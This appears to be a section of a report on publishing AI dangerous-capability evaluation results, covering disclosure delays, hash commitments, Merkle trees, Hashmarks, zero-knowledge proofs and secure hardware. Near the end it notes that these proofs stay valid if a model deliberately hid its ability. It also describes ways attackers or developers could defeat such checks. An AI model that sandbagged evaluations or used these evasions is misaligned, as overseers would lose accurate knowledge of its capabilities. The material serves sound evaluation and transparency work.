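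The wording is safe only when published with those particular totals. If the developer had also published the six scores for stages 1 and 2, readers could see that the model beat the experts in two of those cells, with scores of 14 and 12. They could then infer from "three of the nine" that the third was at stage 3, and an attacker who tried the three stage 3 cells in random order would find it in two tries on average. The reviewer therefore has to check the attestation against everything already published.

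The developer and the reviewer should also agree before the test that the reviewer will publish a statement whatever the results are, and that it will cover the same questions each time. Otherwise a developer could ask for a statement only when it expected a good one, and a reviewer with doubts could avoid a quarrel by publishing nothing.

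## Publishing later and proving it now

If the harm from publishing a result shrinks with time, a developer can withhold the result at first and publish it later. Readers will then need some assurance that the developer did not alter it in the meantime, and the developer can provide this cryptographically on the day of the test.

### How long a secret has to last

The US National Archives opens individual census returns 72 years after each census. It released the 1950 returns in 2022 and will release the 1960 returns in 2032. After 72 years, most of the adults counted have died, although some of the children may still be alive.

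People who find software flaws wait a much shorter time before publishing. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the maintainer privately, then publishes the flaw once the maintainer has released a patch or a deadline has passed. Without a deadline, a slow maintainer could leave users exposed indefinitely. Anthropic, whose models find many such flaws, has used a 90-day deadline and will shorten it in January, according to its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). The Frontier Model Forum suggests a similar approach for weaknesses that biological evaluations reveal in AI models.

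| Secret | Delay before wider release | What should have ended the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Individual census returns | 72 years | Most of the people have died |
| Software flaws, Anthropic's policy until the end of 2026 | Until a patch, or 90 days | Users have a fix |
| Software flaws, Anthropic's policy from January 2027 | Until a patch, or 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others | Users have a fix |
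| A weakness in an AI model (the Forum's suggestion) | Until the developer fixes it, or a set time such as 12 months | The weakness no longer works |

Anthropic's reason for the change is that AI models increasingly find the same flaws independently. If there is a 3% chance each month that somebody else will find a particular flaw, it has a 91% chance of staying private for three months. If the monthly chance is 20%, the flaw has an 80% chance of staying private for one month but only a 51% chance for three, so a long delay mostly keeps it from defenders.

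People who have not installed a patch remain at risk after its release, because attackers can study the patch to find the flaw and then attack them. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), Carlini, Cheng and colleagues describe how the model turned one published Linux fix into a working attack in under a day, for less than $2,000. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic will therefore generally wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details.

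Delaying publication helps less with biological results, because most of the hazards they reveal can't be patched. If a report revealed that a model was unusually good at one step of growing a virus, that step would still work a year later, and newer models would probably be better at it. Vaccines and drugs can reduce the harm, but they take years to develop and protect against only some agents. The Forum's 12-month period makes more sense for a jailbreak that produces biological answers, because the developer can fix it as quickly as any other jailbreak.

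Some cyber results also stay dangerous. Suppose each of the 17 tasks that the model solved in domain B at stage 3 of the invented evaluation relied on a particular software flaw. The developer could publish the model's answers once users had installed the patches. But if the model solved those tasks through a general skill at attacking one type of system, patching the flaws would not remove that skill.

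In coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a vulnerability sets a deadline to press somebody else to act. A developer that promises to publish its own awkward result in a year is setting a deadline for itself, and it can extend that deadline unless a regulator or a contract prevents it.

### Committing to a hidden score

A cryptographic commitment is a published code that fixes the content of a hidden document. It must be hiding, meaning nobody can learn the content from the code, and binding, meaning the person who made it cannot later produce different content that matches the code.

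The usual tool is a hash function, which turns a document of any length into a short string of characters. The same document always gives the same hash, but even a small change to the document gives an unrelated hash. For example, under the widely used function SHA-256, the hash of "17" begins 4523540f and the hash of "16" begins b17ef6d1. Nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the hash to the document.

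A plain hash would not hide the model's score in domain B at stage 3. A score out of 20 has only 21 possible values, so an attacker with a laptop can hash every number from 0 to 20 in a fraction of a second and see which result matches.

The developer therefore has to add a long random string *r* to the score before hashing it:

commitment = *H*(score, *r*)

If *r* has 256 random bits, an attacker would have to try 21 × 2²⁵⁶ combinations, which is impossible in practice. To open the commitment later, the developer publishes the 17 and *r*, and anyone can repeat the calculation. A developer that wanted to claim a 9 instead would need another string that gave the same hash. Finding any two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, or roughly ten trillion years at a billion billion attempts per second.

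The developer must also keep *r* safe, because nobody can open the commitment without it. A developer with a bad result might lose *r* on purpose, so an outside party should hold a copy. A reviewer who attests to the hidden table can print the commitment in the attestation, so that the public can later check that the published table is the one the reviewer saw.

### Opening one score without the others

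A developer with many results can combine their hashes in a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree. For the invented evaluation, the developer would hash each of the nine scores with its label and a separate random string. It would then join the hashes in pairs and hash each pair, carrying any unpaired hash up to the next level, and repeating until one hash remained. The developer publishes only this last hash, called the root.

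Suppose it later wants to reveal only the score of 14 in domain A at stage 1. It publishes the label, the score, the score's random string and at most four other hashes from the tree. A reader combines these step by step and checks that the result equals the root. A reader can't learn anything about the other eight scores from the extra hashes, because each score has its own random string. In a tree of all 180 answers, revealing one answer would take at most eight extra hashes.

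The root does not show how many items are in the tree, so a developer could commit to all 21 possible scores for domain B at stage 3, each in a separate place, and later open only the commitment to a score of 9. Each commitment would be binding, but the developer could still choose which score to reveal. Less obviously, it could run the test ten times, commit to every result and open only the lowest. The developer therefore has to publish the number of commitments and what each one stands for, and account for any that it never opens.

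Another kind of commitment lets readers check a total without seeing its parts. A Pedersen commitment to a score *m* with a random number *r* is

*C* = *g*^*m* × *h*^*r*

where *g* and *h* are fixed public elements of a suitable mathematical group. Multiplying the nine commitments together gives a commitment to the sum of the nine scores. The developer can then publish the total of 78 and the sum of its nine random numbers, and readers can confirm that the hidden scores really add up to 78. It must also prove that each score lies between 0 and 20, or it could offset an impossible 40 with a −20. Short proofs of this exist. Similar proofs could show that three of the nine committed scores are above 10 without revealing which three, though none of them would show that the committed scores are true.

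### Anthropic's commitments to unpublished flaws

Anthropic has made commitments of this kind for software flaws since April 2026. When it announced Claude Mythos Preview, over 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched, so the company could not describe those. Carlini and colleagues accepted that this made some of their claims hard to verify. They published the hashes of 15 documents, each a report of a flaw or a working attack, and promised to replace each hash with the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. They noted that the hashes did not prove anything about the contents of the documents, which "could be empty".

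By 17 July Anthropic had not replaced any of the 15 hashes, but it was not necessarily late, because the deadline for a flaw reported on the day of the announcement was 20 August. Anthropic has since published a flaw in Firecracker, a program that runs virtual machines. The flaw seems to fit the description of one of the 15, but readers can confirm the match only if Anthropic also publishes the file behind the April hash.

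In May, Anthropic started a much larger public ledger of commitments. On its disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026) listed 7,349 commitments on 2 November and said it had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, who had patched 629. The ledger marked only 217 entries as fixed, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). Anthropic has probably opened about that many commitments, or about 3% of the total.

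One opened entry, Anthropic's *ANT-2026-BH289AV8 · c-blosc2* (2026), concerns a memory error in a data-compression library. Anthropic dates the commitment to 9 April and the opening to 17 August. Anyone can download the committed document, hash it and compare the result with the ledger. The document contains a title, a one-sentence description and a severity rating, but the fields for technical details, location and steps to reproduce the flaw are empty. The commitment therefore proves that Anthropic had a brief claim about the flaw. An outside security firm's confirmation is better evidence that the flaw was real.

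The ledger avoids the main weakness of a bare hash tree, because readers can see how many commitments there are. In *About this dashboard* (2026), Anthropic promises never to remove a hash, even if it withdraws the finding. But if it withdraws a finding before opening it, readers see only the hash and the date, so they cannot tell a false alarm from a finding that Anthropic would rather not discuss. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) reports that the ledger had 245 withdrawn entries and 202 fixed ones in September. Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws.

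Anthropic also does not include a dedicated random string among the items it hashes. Each finding has a secret identifier with eight random-looking letters and digits, which partly serves the same purpose. But there are at most 2.8 trillion such identifiers, and a computer testing a billion a second could try them all in 47 minutes. The main protection is that an attacker would also have to guess the exact wording of the finding. That is probably enough for a technical report, but not for a score out of 20.

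The dates are less reliable than the contents. Anthropic takes each commitment date from its own records and warns that this date can be earlier than the day it calculated the hash. Garrity found that the opening dates did not match the days the details appeared, because Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice, both times in bulk. A hash proves that a document existed by a certain date only if an outsider had seen the hash by then, so a developer should send each commitment to an independent timestamping service immediately.

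A commitment also doesn't force anyone to open it. Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* reports that in June, ten entries had passed Anthropic's 90-day deadline without being opened. In November, Anthropic acknowledged that some serious flaws were past the deadline and still unpublished, and gave the software's maintainers another 30 days. The extension may have been the responsible choice for users of unpatched software, but it shows how easily a developer can postpone its own deadline.

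Timelock encryption would take away that choice. A group of independent servers publishes a new value every few seconds, and the developer encrypts its document so that only the value due on a chosen date can unlock it. Nobody can then stop the release, even if the patch is late. Timelocks therefore suit results that are certain to be harmless by the chosen date, and few biological results meet that condition.

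### Question sets with hashed answers

*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) uses hashes to let anyone run a dangerous-capability test without seeing the correct answers. Experts write questions and hash their answers. An auditor sends each expert the others' questions, and the experts hash their answers to those too. The auditor keeps only the questions on which enough experts' hashes agree, then publishes them with the hashed answers, without seeing the answers in plain text. A developer can hash its model's answer to each question and check for a match.

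The answers must be hard to guess and also exact, because a single different character changes the whole hash. The experts can't add a secret random string, as a developer would with a hidden score, because developers must be able to reproduce the hash. They add the question instead, which stops attackers from reusing one list of hashed guesses for every question but doesn't stop them from guessing.

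Bricman therefore proposes a deliberately slow hash function that takes about a minute on one core of an ordinary processor. A developer could check a model's answers to 100 questions in under two hours. An attacker with a list of 10,000 chemical names would need about a week to try them all on one core, but only ten minutes on 1,000 rented cores. A capable model can shorten the search by suggesting the most likely answers first. If the right answer is among its first 100 guesses, the attacker will find it within 100 minutes on a single core.

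The questions remain readable, so they can still create an attention hazard. Bricman suggests mixing in many harmless questions as false leads, but this makes the score less informative. If only 10% of the questions concern serious dangers, a model could score 90% and miss all of them. A developer can also lie about its score, and outsiders cannot detect this if the developer tested a private version of the model.

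### Proving that a model earned its score

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer could in principle use one to prove that a particular hidden model scored 17 out of 20 on a particular set of hidden questions. In 2024 Tobin South and co-authors demonstrated proofs of test results for models with secret weights, though the test data were public.

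Such proofs are expensive for large language models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a prototype that lets a company commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the proof multiplies the cost of running the model by 70 to 95. A typical attack by GPT-6.2 Astra on the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network costs $168, so proving every response in one would cost roughly $12,000 to $16,000 at the same ratio. A large developer could easily afford that for a few important results.

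FlashProve proves where a response came from but not what score it earned. To prove the score, the developer would also have to prove that it used the agreed questions and graded the answers by the agreed rules. That is fairly simple for multiple-choice questions, but much harder if a human expert grades the answers or the model has to attack a simulated network. Readers would also need evidence that the committed model is the one the developer sells, and that the developer did not run the test many times and prove only the lowest score.

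Secure hardware is an option that requires less computation. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the machine's owner cannot read, and then sign a statement of exactly which program they ran. The developer loads its model, the evaluator loads its questions, and the machine releases only the score, so neither side sees the other's secrets. Christoph Schnabl and co-authors built a prototype in 2025 that ran standard benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1 in this way. In 2024 Jianwei Zhu and co-authors found that this protection slowed language models on Nvidia's H100 chips by less than 7% for most typical queries.

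With secure hardware, readers still have to trust the chip and whoever has physical access to it. In 2025 American researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from protected Intel and AMD machines, and could then forge the signed statements. A developer that tests its model on its own machines has the physical access required for such an attack. The machines should therefore be in a building that neither the developer nor the evaluator controls, such as a government institute's data centre.

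These methods can show that a record is unchanged or that a computation took place, but not that the test was a good one. Suppose the developer's team had spent only an afternoon on elicitation, and the model had solved 9 of the 20 tasks in domain B at stage 3 instead of 17. The developer could commit to a score of 9, prove that its model produced that score and repeat the test inside secure hardware, and every proof would be valid. The proofs would also be valid if the model had deliberately hidden its ability.

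Commitments help more with this problem if the developer makes them before the test. It could commit to its prompts, computing budget, grading rules and the score that would change its conclusion, then reveal them to a reviewer afterwards. The reviewer could be sure that the developer had not rewritten the plan to suit the result, but would still have to judge whether a determined attacker could have got more out of the model.
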